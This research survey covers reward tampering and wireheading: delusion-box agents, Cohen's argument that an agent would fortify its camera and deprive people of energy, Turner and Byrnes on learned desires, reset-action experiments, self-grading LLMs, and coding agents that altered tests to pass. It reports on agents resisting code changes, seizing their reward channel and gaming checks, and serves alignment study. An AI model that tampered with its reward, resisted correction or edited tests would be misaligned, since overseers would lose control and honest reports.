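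The knowledge-seeking agent gains utility when an observation rules out environments that it had considered possible. If it programs the box to output a certain sequence and then sees that sequence, it learns only that there is a box. Let $B$ be the set of environments that contain a box, and let $q$ be the true environment. As long as the agent keeps using the box, every environment in $B$ remains possible, so $\rho(h)$ cannot fall below $\rho(B)$. By observing the inner environment, the agent can push $\rho(h)$ down towards $\rho(q)$, which is smaller. It therefore won't use the box all the time, although it might use it occasionally. This argument concerns an ideal version of the agent that already knows which environment it is in, but Ring and Orseau expect the learning version to behave similarly.

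The knowledge-seeking agent's utility function, like those of the other three agents, depends only on its history. So a goal defined on inputs does not always lead to self-deception, but it does when the agent can easily produce the inputs that score highest. An agent can easily produce a reward of 1, but the output of a program it wrote won't surprise it for long.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Such an agent is little help to people who want a particular change in the world, because seeking knowledge of apricots gives it no reason to put one on a plate. It also chooses actions that make its inputs as unpredictable as possible, so a long series of coin tosses might meet its goal as well as a discovery would.

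### When the environment can rewrite the agent

So far, nothing has been able to read or change the agent's program. Ring and Orseau next place it inside the inner environment, where other things can do both, while an infinitely fast outside device runs it. They also define a survival agent, which receives a utility of 1 at each step if its code matches the original, and 0 otherwise.

They then consider a special case in which the reward-seeking agent's program can change into only one other program, a simpleton that always takes the same action and sets the box to output a reward of 0. The original agent can falsify its reward and still see the true observations, including the true reward. The best policy keeps the reward at 1 as long as the agent's code is intact, and the reward stays at 0 once the code changes. If the code survives for 60 of the next 100 steps, the agent receives a total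 reward of 60, which is also the total utility a survival agent would receive. The two agents therefore rank all plans the same way, so the best reward-seeking agent acts exactly like the best survival agent.

This agent no longer plans for the task its designers had in mind. It still has reason to watch the world, which contains whatever might change its code, and to be cautious. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the survival agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. After enough experience of this, the agent never tries that action again, so it never finds out if the action later becomes safe.

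The other agents face a conflict. A goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe state in which it can use the box undisturbed, which Ring and Orseau suggest it could reach by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. A prediction-seeking agent has to look at the world to notice dangers, but it makes prediction errors while it looks. The knowledge-seeking agent also needs to keep its code intact, but survival alone does not meet its goal, because it must keep finding things it did not expect.

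Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs, although they give proofs where they can. Reward-seeking and survival match exactly only in the special case, and only for an ideal agent that already knows its environment. The match also fails if someone rewrites the agent's code but leaves the box producing rewards of 1, because the original agent would lose no reward and have no reason to resist the change. Real reward-seeking agents would plausibly act like survival agents whenever people respond to tampering by shutting the agent down or repairing it, since that ends the stream of rewards.

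### A number on a display

Ring and Orseau's agents come to believe there is a box that could raise their utility, but they never have to work out what their rewards are about. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) study an agent that has to learn this from experience, and argue that it can never distinguish a message about its goal from what the message is meant to report.

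Their example avoids the difficulty of measuring what people want by assuming a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera points at the display, a program turns the image into a number, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The designers hope that the agent will learn which actions raise the number and so make the world better.

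Let $b_t$ be the number on the display and $c_t$ the number the camera reads. The agent can explain its rewards in two ways:

- The distal hypothesis, $D$, is that the reward equals the displayed number, $r_t = b_t$.
- The proximal hypothesis, $C$, is that the reward equals the number the camera reads, $r_t = c_t$.

In normal operation the two numbers are always equal, so both hypotheses predict every past reward perfectly. By Bayes' rule,

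$$\frac{P(C \mid \text{data})}{P(D \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(C)}{P(D)}.$$

The agent's relative confidence in the two hypotheses never changes, however much data it collects. Arbital's apricot example has the same structure, because the button and the apricot always coincided during the first phase of training.

But the agent can test the two hypotheses. Suppose the display shows 0.3, and the agent holds a piece of paper with 0.9 written on it in front of the camera. The distal hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.3 and the proximal hypothesis predicts 0.9. The reward is 0.9, so the agent drops the distal hypothesis and starts to maximise what the camera reads. If it had kept the distal hypothesis, it would have tried to improve the world, because we assume the display is correct.

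The displayed number can affect the reward only through the camera, so whenever the two disagree, the reward follows the camera, and no experiment could show otherwise. The same reasoning applies further along the chain, where the agent might ask whether its reward is the camera's reading or the number in a wire behind the camera. The agent may eventually conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied people, and Cohen and colleagues say no observation can refute this.

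The problem extends beyond rewards to agents that infer people's goals by watching what they do. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen points out that such an agent receives recordings of human actions through a machine. It could infer that people's goal was to have human-like actions entered into that machine, and then take over the machine to keep entering them.

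### What each assumption contributes

Cohen and colleagues predict this behavior in reward-trained agents only under six assumptions, which Cohen set out in the interview. Each assumption supports a different step of the argument, so a designer could block the argument by making any one of them false.

| Assumption about the agent | Step it supports | Case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would | It considers both the display and the camera | A narrow task that needs no such reasoning |
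| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | It sees a reason to find out which hypothesis is true | An agent built to plan differently, as Cohen has done in theory |
| It has no strong initial bias towards the distal hypothesis | It finds the proximal hypothesis plausible enough to test | A chess program |
| Experiments cost it little | It carries out the test | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards |
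| Its range of actions includes some way to gain lasting control of its reward | It can protect the camera's reading from interference | An agent whose actions cannot affect anything outside a sealed room |
| It can beat a less capable opponent whenever winning is possible | People cannot stop it | An agent not much more capable than people |

Cohen illustrates the value of information with an agent that thinks one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than the other and cares only about its next five rewards. If each reward is at most 1, testing can raise the agent's expected reward by at most about five billionths, so even a test that sacrifices very little reward isn't worth running. If the hypotheses are similarly plausible and the agent plans to act for years, almost any test is worth running.

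The assumption about bias is the easiest to doubt, and whether it holds depends on the task. A chess program could explain its rewards by supposing that it gets them for winning, or that it runs on a computer somewhere on Earth and gets them whenever that computer records a win. The second, proximal hypothesis is far more complicated, so a rational program would never test it, and it would be hard to test by moving pawns. But an agent that does general work in the world already has to understand cameras and computers, so the proximal hypothesis adds little to what it already believes.

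One interviewer suggested creating the bias through training, by putting paper in front of the camera a few times and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that people would need some signal, such as a button, to mark these cases. The agent could then suppose that its reward is whatever the camera reads as long as nobody is pressing the button, which fits all the new data. This proximal hypothesis is slightly more complicated than the old one, while the distal hypothesis hasn't changed. Many such exceptions might make the proximal hypothesis too complicated to consider, and Cohen would like people to study whether that could work.

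Under the first four assumptions, an agent would try to control what its camera reads, and the last two make this disastrous. If the agent only covered the camera, people would notice and turn the agent off, so Cohen expects a capable agent to secure its position first. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article by Cohen and Hutter in The Conversation, describes the result as a fortress around the camera. Asteroids, cosmic rays and people could all damage the camera, and the agent could always use more energy to make such damage a little less likely. People need energy too, for example to grow food, and Cohen and Hutter argue that the agent would leave them none.

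Designers might try to use other advanced AI systems as guards. Cohen told Hear This Idea that if the same argument applies to the guards, they also want maximal reward, so the most capable agent could offer to secure it for all of them, and none would have a reason to refuse. Cohen assumes here that the guards pursue reward in the same way, so the reply does not support the claim that any of them do.

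That claim is the weakest point in applying the argument to trained systems. If an agent is by definition trying to maximise its reward, it learns from the camera test only how the reward reaches it. AIXI is such an agent because its designer wrote reward maximisation into its rule for choosing actions. A trained neural network has such a rule only if training produced one.

### Whether reward becomes the agent's aim

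In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that training by reward will usually not produce an agent whose main aim is reward. The essay mainly concerns policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network's policy directly. In a simple method of this kind, called REINFORCE, the training program changes the network's parameters $\theta$ after an action $a$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h),$$

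where $R$ is the reward that followed, $\pi_\theta(a \mid h)$ is the probability the network gave to the action, and $\alpha$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. A large reward makes the same action much more likely in similar situations. The reward determines how much the network changes, but the network need never receive the reward as an input or represent it at all. In Turner's phrase, reward "chisels" patterns of thought into an agent.

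Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments, the robot's network is probably processing the rubbish, the bin and the robot's arm, so training strengthens the connections between recognising rubbish and putting it away. Later, the robot learns that pressing the button updates its network. It could press the button itself, but this would train it to press buttons rather than put rubbish away, so a robot that cares about putting rubbish away has a reason to leave the button alone.

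This reverses the conclusion about the delusion box. A reward-seeking agent evaluates a plan to take control of the button by how much reward it would then receive, whereas Turner's robot evaluates the same plan by how much rubbish would end up in the bin.

One objection is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward, so it should eventually select agents that try to get it. Turner answers that training selects equally for everything that coincides with reward. If the agent receives reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects as much as for getting reward. He adds that evolution selected people for the number of descendants they leave, but few people make that their aim. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and acts only on lives people have actually lived. A training algorithm can discard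 poor policies much faster and, if it has a model of the world, can also test policies in situations that have never occurred. Evolution hasn't had time to adapt people to sperm banks, but an algorithm could take them into account as soon as its model included them.

Some reinforcement learning algorithms are proven to find the policy that earns the most reward, and that policy might involve tampering. Turner points out that the proofs rely on conditions that don't hold in practice. For example, a real robot that had to try every action would soon destroy itself. Turner's argument works for agents that learn only from what they have tried, but it is weaker for agents that can plan, because they can work out that covering the camera would raise their reward without having tried it.

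Turner accepts that AIXI would kill people and then tamper with its reward forever, so he does not dispute what Ring and Orseau say about their reward-seeking agent. But he denies that trained systems come to resemble AIXI as they grow more capable. Cohen's main reply is that a general agent has to discover new goals as it works. Suppose an agent plays each of many video games 50 times before it moves on to the next. To do well in each new game, it has to look for something, such as the score, that indicates what counts as success. It then treats an observation as evidence about its goal, and may be able to tamper with that observation. Cohen also doubts that an agent could become far better than any person at getting reward without trying to get it.

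Turner and Cohen disagree partly about words. Turner would say that a chess program just wants to win, and Cohen would say that it believes reward comes from winning, but both expect it to play chess. They disagree in substance about agents that have to keep finding out what counts as success after training. Turner's case is stronger for a robot with one long-practised task, and Cohen's is stronger for an agent that gets a new task every hour and relies on a score or a user's approval to tell whether it has done well.

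Turner's argument also leaves several other failures possible. If training selects for everything that goes with reward, it selects for getting the button pressed as much as for putting rubbish away, and only the network's existing concepts can favour one over the other. The essay also quotes Quintin Pope's remark that even a robot that doesn't want reward might take control of the button, to stop people from changing its values.

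In a later post on his website, TurnTrout, Turner withdrew one of his arguments. He had assumed that agents would not know about reward early in training, so training would have no thoughts about reward to strengthen. But language models have read about reward before their reinforcement learning begins. They have also read that clever AI systems try to maximise it, and Turner suggests that they may come to act out this stereotype. He also thinks it would be easy to deliberately make a language model prioritise reward. For these reasons, he now considers it more likely than he did in 2022 that a model will aim for reward, though he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce this aim spontaneously.

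The post also separates two meanings of "reward hacking". One is pursuing the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the function that computes it. The other is specification gaming, in which an agent earns the reward in an unintended way. Ring and Orseau give the example of a robot that is rewarded for moving forward while avoiding obstacles and learns to drive in circles. Its sensor readings are correct, and it is moving forward. Turner's argument applies only to the first kind, so an agent that games its task is not a counterexample. An agent that tampers with its reward isn't necessarily one either, since it might want the reward as a means to something else. Turner says researchers can't yet reliably tell these motives apart, even when a model writes that it is trying to get more reward.

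### Desires that attach to concepts

Steve Byrnes, in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, considers agents that do plan, using a learned world model. Turner's original argument doesn't clearly cover these. Byrnes divides such an agent into two parts. One is a planner, whose desires attach to concepts in its world model. The other is a simple process, which he calls a demon, that edits those desires whenever the reward differs from what the agent predicted. The demon doesn't understand the world, so it uses a rule of thumb, such as giving credit to whatever the agent is thinking about at the time. In simplified form, the change in the desirability $V$ of an active concept is

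$$\Delta V = \alpha\,(r - \hat{r}),$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\hat{r}$ is the reward the agent predicted.

The rule explains why an agent can learn about its reward signal without coming to want it. Suppose a child eats candy, each piece gives a reward of 1, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. If the predicted reward is the current desirability of candy, that desirability rises from 0 to 0.5, 0.75, and 0.875, and approaches 1. Years later, the child learns that candy is rewarding because it causes certain signals in the brain. The concept of candy already predicts the reward, so the prediction error is close to zero and the concept of brain signals gains almost no desirability. Byrnes calls this effect "finders keepers".

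Timing may also protect the original desire. If credit goes mainly to what the agent had in mind just before an unexpected reward, the reward signal arrives too late to receive much of it. But credit assignment may favour simple patterns in the agent's sensory inputs over abstract concepts, which would draw desires towards what happens at the sensor. Byrnes therefore distinguishes a weak drive to increase the reward signal, other things being equal, from a strong drive that excludes all other desires. He thinks the weak drive is more likely, as it seems to be in people, most of whom like to feel good but also care about other things.

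Under Byrnes's rule, an agent's desires don't change just because it reads about cameras and works out that the piece of paper in Cohen's experiment would raise its reward. But if the agent expects a reward of 0.3, holds up the paper and receives 0.9, the error is 0.6, and the demon gives credit to whatever the agent has in mind, which probably includes the paper. A few repetitions could produce a new desire. Byrnes's agent might hold up the paper out of curiosity or by accident, but it lacks the reason Cohen's agent has for running the experiment, which is to find out what reward depends on.

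Byrnes does not claim that these agents are safe. By default, an agent that understood the demon would try to disable it, since the demon could edit away the agent's current desires. Designers would want the agent to accept the edits, but that requires a further desire, which ordinary rewards may not produce.

*Reward button alignment* (Byrnes, 2025) also describes a case in which credit for reward would go to the wrong thing. Designers connect the reward function to a button on a wall and let the agent watch on a video feed as people press it. They first let the agent learn about the world, and they keep its other motives weak. Each press is conspicuous and comes immediately before a reward, so it gets the credit. Byrnes compares this to addiction. Telling the agent about the button wouldn't be enough to make it want presses, but after a few presses it would want more and could make long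 plans to get them.

For a while, this would make the agent useful. A person could give it \$100,000 and promise to press the button once they had withdrawn a billion dollars from the same account and spent a year checking that the agent hadn't used illegal or underhand methods. But once the agent could take control of the button, it would. Byrnes finds it hard to predict what the agent would do next, but it might force people to press the button, build a robot to press it, or build more buttons, and it would probably want to remove anyone who could interfere.

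Hiding the button would prevent this particular attachment. If designers paused an agent after it sent an email, scored the email, and delivered the reward as they restarted it, the agent would have no button press to want. The credit would go to sending a good email. Byrnes still expects such an agent to try to copy itself onto the internet and gain power there.

The agent with the visible button doesn't fit either of Cohen's hypotheses. It wants the button on the wall to be pressed, and it may have no interest in either the number that reaches its training program or what people were rewarding it for. Its goal is grounded in the world but concerns the wrong part of it.

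## Experiments in which trained agents alter their own reward signals

The oldest evidence on whether learners will bypass the things that normally bring reward comes from rats. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, reported that rats would work with no reward other than a brief electric current in their brains. The discovery was accidental. Thompson (1999), in the memoir *James Olds*, quotes Olds's account of how an electrode missed its target and the rat kept returning to the corner where it had received the current. A rat with a lever soon stimulated itself about once every five seconds. After 24 hours without food, one rat ran down a passage baited with mash, stopped halfway at the point where the current came on, and never went to the food. The term "wireheading" goes back to these experiments. The rats did not know how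 their reward worked. People had installed the wire, and the rats learned by trial and error to seek the current.

An agent that plans can find a way to alter its reward signal without trial and error. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) presents a browser demonstration of agents modelled on AIXI. The agent searches a maze for a tile that dispenses rewards. Another tile changes the agent's sensors so that every later observation carries a reward of about $10^{16}$. The agent plans six steps ahead, so it looks for the dispenser until the second tile is within six steps, then goes straight to that tile. Afterwards it does nothing useful, because every action brings the same reward. The demonstration shows what such an agent could gain by tampering, but it isn't evidence of what training would lead an agent to do, because this agent, like AIXI, is designed to maximise reward.

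### A reward with a ceiling

In that maze, tampering earns the agent far more reward than anything else it could do. Some researchers have therefore proposed bounded rewards, which leave an agent little to gain from extreme behaviour. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether a bound stops an agent from tampering with its own reward.

In the main task, DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid within 640 steps. It sees only a seven-by-seven patch of squares and has seven actions. The reward is $1 - 0.9\,t/640$ for reaching the goal at step $t$ and zero for failing.

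Metoyer added a homeostatic reward, which works like relief from hunger. The agent has three needs, $h_{\text{explore}}$, $h_{\text{grasp}}$ and $h_{\text{open}}$, each between 0 and 1. They start at 0.5 and grow by a small amount $g$ at every step. A view the agent has not yet seen in that episode lowers the first need by 0.1. Picking up an object empties the second, and opening or closing a door empties the third. The drive is the sum of the squared needs,

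$$D_t = h_{\text{explore}}^2 + h_{\text{grasp}}^2 + h_{\text{open}}^2,$$

and the reward at each step is the fall in the drive, $r_t = D_t - D_{t+1}$. Picking up the key early on takes the grasp need from about 0.5 to 0, which pays about 0.25. When the needs grow, the reward is negative.

Over an episode of $T$ steps, all the intermediate values cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - D_T \le D_0 = 3 \times 0.5^2 = 0.75.$$

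The drive cannot be negative, so no behaviour can earn more than 0.75 in relief. Relieving a need that has grown during the episode only restores the reward lost as it grew. The limit also holds if rewards are discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. The sum then subtracts each later drive $D_t$ with weight $\gamma^{t-1}$ and adds it back with the smaller weight $\gamma^t$, except for the last drive, which is only subtracted. No later drive can therefore raise the total.

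In some runs, Metoyer made the seventh action, which otherwise does nothing, set all three needs to zero. This is input tampering, because the needs are supposed to record whether the agent has explored, found the key and opened the door, and the reset changes that record without the agent doing any of these things. A reset at the first step gives the agent the full reward of 0.75. The reset does not raise the maximum reward, because the drive could reach zero without it.

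### What the agents learned

Metoyer trained the agents with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, for two million steps per run. The agents trained at two growth rates, each with and without normalisation, which rescales the learning signals in each batch to a common size. Each of the four settings had 20 runs. Without the reset action, 71 of the 80 runs learned to solve DoorKey, and all nine failures came from the setting with fast growth and normalisation. With the reset action, 2 of 80 runs learned to solve it. In a second task, KeyCorridor, where the agent has to unlock a door and pick up a ball, the reset action cut successful runs from 20 of 20 to 0 of 20.

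PPO failed to learn the task, and the trained agents' behaviour stayed close to random. It does not fit the explanation that they had learned to press the reset instead of working, as the rats did with the lever. An agent choosing among its seven actions at random would press the reset on 14.3% of steps. With slow growth ($g = 1/160$), the trained agents pressed it on only 6.1% of steps with normalisation and 9.6% without. With fast growth ($g = 1/40$), the figures were 27.0% and 18.9%. The entropy of their policies, a measure of randomness, was between 1.84 and 1.94, and the maximum for seven actions is $\ln 7 \approx 1.95$. They picked up the key in 73% to 92% of episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17%, and they usually wandered until time ran out. Metoyer therefore avoids saying that PPO learned to tamper.

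### Why the reward was not to blame

An agent can earn at most 0.75 in an episode that ends without reaching the goal. If some route to the goal earns more, the best policy must solve the task. Metoyer checked whether such a route exists on 200 layouts of DoorKey. He took the shortest solution to each layout and added a reset at the start, with or without another just before the goal. The better of the two routes earned at least 1.46 on every layout. With slow growth, the better route used one reset on 143 layouts and two on the other 57. With fast growth, it used two on all 200. The trained agents earned between 0.69 and 0.72.

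An exact calculation on a smaller grid, which required no exploration, gives the value of the reset. Compared with solving the task and never tampering, the best use of the reset added 0.012 with slow growth and 0.048 with fast growth. The agents therefore had almost nothing to gain by tampering, and they ended training with less than half the available reward. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent uses its delusion box because that is its best plan, whereas the best plan here was to do the task. Someone who looked only at the agents' incentives would therefore have expected no trouble.

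Metoyer ran the check on the 200 layouts after the experiments, and it assumes the agent can see the whole grid. But the agents without a reset had the same narrow view as the others, and with slow growth and normalisation they typically solved the task in about 20 steps, for a reward of about 0.97. In the settings where every run succeeded, they also collected 0.56 to 0.74 in relief. An agent with the reset could have received the same amounts by never pressing it.

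Why PPO missed this is less clear. Metoyer offers an explanation but did not test it. A nearly random agent presses the reset dozens of times per episode, so its needs stay close to zero and it collects almost the whole 0.75 without learning anything. The trained agents collected 93% to 96% of it. The relief can teach an agent little except when to press, and these frequent small signals may drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal. The formula also implies that once a reset has emptied the grasp and open needs, picking up the key and opening the door earn almost no reward, so the agent loses the rewards that would have led it towards the goal. This loss cannot be the full explanation, because agents with no needs at all did better than agents with a reset.

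The logs are consistent with the agents never having learned the task. In 79 of the 80 runs, the agent reached the goal by chance, typically after about 27,000 steps. Agents in 77 of those runs later failed, and only seven of them had partly learned to reach the goal before their success declined.

### Charging for the reset

Metoyer then made each press cost something. The table shows DoorKey with slow growth and normalisation:

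| Reward and actions | Runs that solved the task, of 20 | Typical share of steps spent on the reset |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 11 | no reset |
| Needs, without a reset | 20 | no reset |
| Needs, with a free reset | 1 | 6.1% |
| Needs, with a reset costing 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% |
| Needs, with a reset costing 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% |
| Needs, with a reset costing 1 | 20 | 0.0% |

Having needs helped the agent a great deal when it could relieve them only by acting in the grid, but when it could empty them directly, it did worse than an agent with no needs.

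On the smaller grid, the best policy stops using the reset once the penalty per press exceeds 0.0114. With a penalty of 0.01, just below that threshold, PPO kept pressing the reset and usually failed. With a penalty of 0.1, every run solved the task, although learning took longer than without a reset and agents in seven runs still pressed the reset at least once per episode. Metoyer did not test penalties in between. The penalty was easy to apply because the reset was a single action that the training program could recognise, but a designer who does not know how an agent might tamper cannot penalise the tampering this way.

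### Predictions that failed

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each of the four main rounds of experiments, and 9 of the 23 were wrong. In one of the wrong ones, Metoyer expected that with a penalty of 0.1, agents would keep tampering in 17 of the 20 runs and solve the task in only three.

Several others concerned farming, in which the agent repeatedly drops the key and picks it up again because each pickup relieves the grasp need. Farming is specification gaming rather than tampering, since the agent really does pick up the key. In DoorKey without a reset but with normalisation, farming became more common as the needs grew faster. The agent farmed in none of the 20 runs at $g = 1/160$, in nine at $1/40$, and in 18 at $1/30$. Farming did not benefit the agents overall. At a still faster rate, their total relief was between −1.27 and −1.54 per episode, because the other two needs stayed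 nearly full while they handled the key.

Metoyer's formula predicted how tempting the farming loop would be from the growth rate, the discount factor and the size of the reward. Changing the discount factor cut the predicted temptation by more than half, but 7 of 10 runs farmed both before and after the change. Another hypothesis was that agents get stuck in farming before they first find the goal. If so, starting them in the goal's room early in training should have reduced farming, but 10 of 20 runs still farmed, compared with 9 of 20 without the head start. Metoyer also expected farming in KeyCorridor, but agents there picked up the key repeatedly early in training and then almost always stopped.

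The collapse caused by the reset also occurred in the second task, but lasting farming did not, and calculations from the reward function poorly predicted what PPO would learn. The experiments cover two small tasks and one algorithm, whose configuration varied only in normalisation and one change of discount factor. Metoyer did not vary the PPO setting that encourages randomness. Since the failing agents were nearly random, a different value might change the result.

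### A reward chosen by search

The hand-designed needs may have been the problem. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) used an optimisation program to search for better ones. Each candidate reward had four needs, which the agent could relieve by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, or opening or closing a door. The program could adjust how much each need counted, how far an event relieved it and how fast it grew back. It tried 120 candidates in 12 rounds, using the results of each round to propose the next, and Metoyer kept the candidate that best helped PPO learn two tasks.

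The chosen reward also helped on a harder version of KeyCorridor that the search had never used. Agents trained with it succeeded in 46% of episodes, averaged over training, compared with 0.4% for agents that had only the task reward. Agents with the earlier hand-designed needs succeeded in 77%, but on this task those needs responded only to the events that mattered, picking up the key and opening the locked door.

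Metoyer then added a free reset to DoorKey, one of the two tasks in the search. A reset at the first step would yield 0.64, the most the chosen reward can give in an episode. Because this number was positive, Metoyer predicted in advance that learning would collapse, and it did. Average success over training fell from 83% to 14%, and only 4 of 20 runs solved the task, down from all 20. In separate runs with only the task reward, average success was 29%. Agents with the reset collected an average of 0.637 in relief per episode, compared with 0.592 for agents without it, so they gained less than 0.05 in relief and lost most of a task reward of nearly 1. Late in training, agents with the reset again pressed it less often than a random agent would, on 7.9% of steps.

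The search could not select against rewards that a reset would ruin, because no candidate was ever tested with a reset. Similarly, the rats' drives evolved in surroundings without electrodes. Metoyer suggests including any exploit a designer can foresee in the environments used for the search, but this does not address exploits that nobody foresees.

### The noisy television

A reward for curiosity can go wrong without any reset. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents to seek out whatever they could not predict. At each step, the agent's model $f$ predicts a simplified description $\phi$ of the next observation, and the reward is the size of the error:

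$$r_t = \lVert f(o_t, a_t) - \phi(o_{t+1}) \rVert^2.$$

An agent rewarded for its prediction errors moves on from a place as it learns about it, because its errors there shrink. In many video games, agents with no other reward learned to play fairly well, since dying sends the player back to a familiar starting point, where errors are small. But if an event is truly random, even a perfect model keeps making errors, so the agent keeps receiving reward.

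This problem did not appear in the games, so Burda and colleagues built a nine-room maze to demonstrate it. The maze gave a reward only at the far end. Agents without curiosity never found the goal, while agents with curiosity typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after much longer training.

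Changing the channel is not tampering in the strict sense, because the pictures really are unpredictable and the reward correctly measures the agent's error. But as with the reset, the agent controls a source of reward unrelated to the task. The reset can never raise total relief above 0.75, whereas the television can keep producing reward for as long as the agent watches, so watching it could be the better plan for an agent that values curiosity highly enough.

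Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent has a related weakness, since it values unpredictable inputs. Aslanides compared agents of this kind with one that seeks information, measured by how much it expects an observation to change its beliefs. The agents explored a maze containing a dispenser that gave rewards at random. Such rewards are always unpredictable, but they stop being informative once the agent knows their probability. The agents that valued unpredictability stayed at the dispenser once they found it, and explored about 66% of the maze on average. The information seeker explored about 77%. With a different world model, which treated each tile separately, it explored nearly 99%, compared with 73% and 87% for two versions of the unpredictability-seeking agent.

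### Language models that grade themselves

Developers increasingly have language models judge their own answers and use the judgements in training. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, first work out when it pays an agent to control its reward channel instead of doing its task. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on what the agent observes, and they set three conditions:

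- Some manipulating action yields an expected reward of 1, whatever the state of the world.
- Every action that works on the task yields an expected reward of at most $r_{\text{task}}$, which is less than 1.
- The manipulating action is always available.

An agent that manipulates at every step receives $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \ldots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, the highest total possible. An agent that works on the task for one step and then does whatever is best receives at most $r_{\text{task}} + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is at least

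$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(r_{\text{task}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - r_{\text{task}} > 0.$$

If an agent receives a reward of at most 0.8 per step for doing the task as intended, it gets at least 0.2 less than the full reward at each step. Such an agent is in the same position as one that is certain it has a delusion box. Metoyer's reset does not meet the first condition, because it gives the full reward only once.

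Africa and Ting then trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with the REINFORCE method. The models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence. A program scored each summary by how many words and phrases it shared with a reference summary. In the first training condition, the reward was the true score. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the model received its own grade as the reward.

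When Llama's grades of its own summaries set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the true score stayed near 0.05. When the true score was the reward, that score reached about 0.20. Llama's grades exceeded the true scores by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they did not. Llama therefore overrated its summaries even when its grades did not set the reward, and letting them set it increased the overrating. Some of the 0.55 gap may come from the scoring method, since a good summary can share few words with the reference. On the film reviews, where an answer is either right or wrong, the gap was about 0.20 when the grades set the reward and roughly zero or negative when they did not.

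The rise in grades is good evidence that training will strengthen tampering when tampering raises the reward at every step and takes no skill. The low scores are weaker evidence that the model gave up its task to tamper. When the grade is the whole reward, training does not favour good summaries, because they earn no more reward than bad ones. Mistral still got about 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Metoyer's agents, by contrast, could always earn the task reward as well.

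The experiment also does not show that either model wanted reward. A habit of writing high grades would alone produce the same results as an aim of getting reward, as one would expect from Turner's argument. Africa and Ting warn that a model that understands its situation might inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward, for example to influence whether people deploy it.

In a language-model experiment closer to Metoyer's, Ömer Veysel Çağatan and Xuandong Zhao (2026) tested agents in text versions of gridworlds designed to study safety. According to Metoyer, they found that reinforcement learning locked the agents into locally rewarding strategies before they had discovered safer ones. Adding a little randomness did not help, and a lot made training unstable. In at least one of those tasks, however, the exploit also earned more of the reward used in training, so learning it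 was not a failure to find the policy with the highest training reward.

Language-model agents also interfere with scoring that nobody deliberately put under their control. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026), a paper on tests for coding agents, collects cases in which agents changed the tests or the scoring code so that their work passed without solving the task. These cases show that agents do this, but not how often. If no training follows a test, a false pass brings the agent no reward, so its behaviour must come from what earlier training strengthened. That could be a habit of making checks pass, an aim of getting high scores, or an attempt to satisfy the user by the only route the agent could find, and the altered files look the same in each case.

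## Planning and acting on an internal model without checking the world

An agent that acts on its world model's predictions without checking whether they came true can lose touch with the world, even if it never tampers with its inputs. Designers can't remove this risk by leaving out the world model, because an agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals has one even if nobody built it in.

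### Why capable agents have world models

People often cite the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, as proof that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) argues that the theorem proves much less. Under its assumptions, a good regulator always responds to the same state with the same action, and any such rule qualifies as a model, even one that prescribes the same action in every state.

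Their own theorem concerns agents that can pursue many different goals. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth $n$ is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ if, for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. The theorem also assumes that:

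- the environment has finitely many states, and some course of action can lead from any state to any other;
- the agent has at least two actions, and the probabilities of their results never change;
- the agent observes the whole state, and its policy involves no randomness.

Let $P$ be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Someone who can give the agent goals and see which actions it chooses can then work out an estimate $\hat{P}$ that satisfies, for $n > 1$,

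$$\lvert \hat{P} - P \rvert \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

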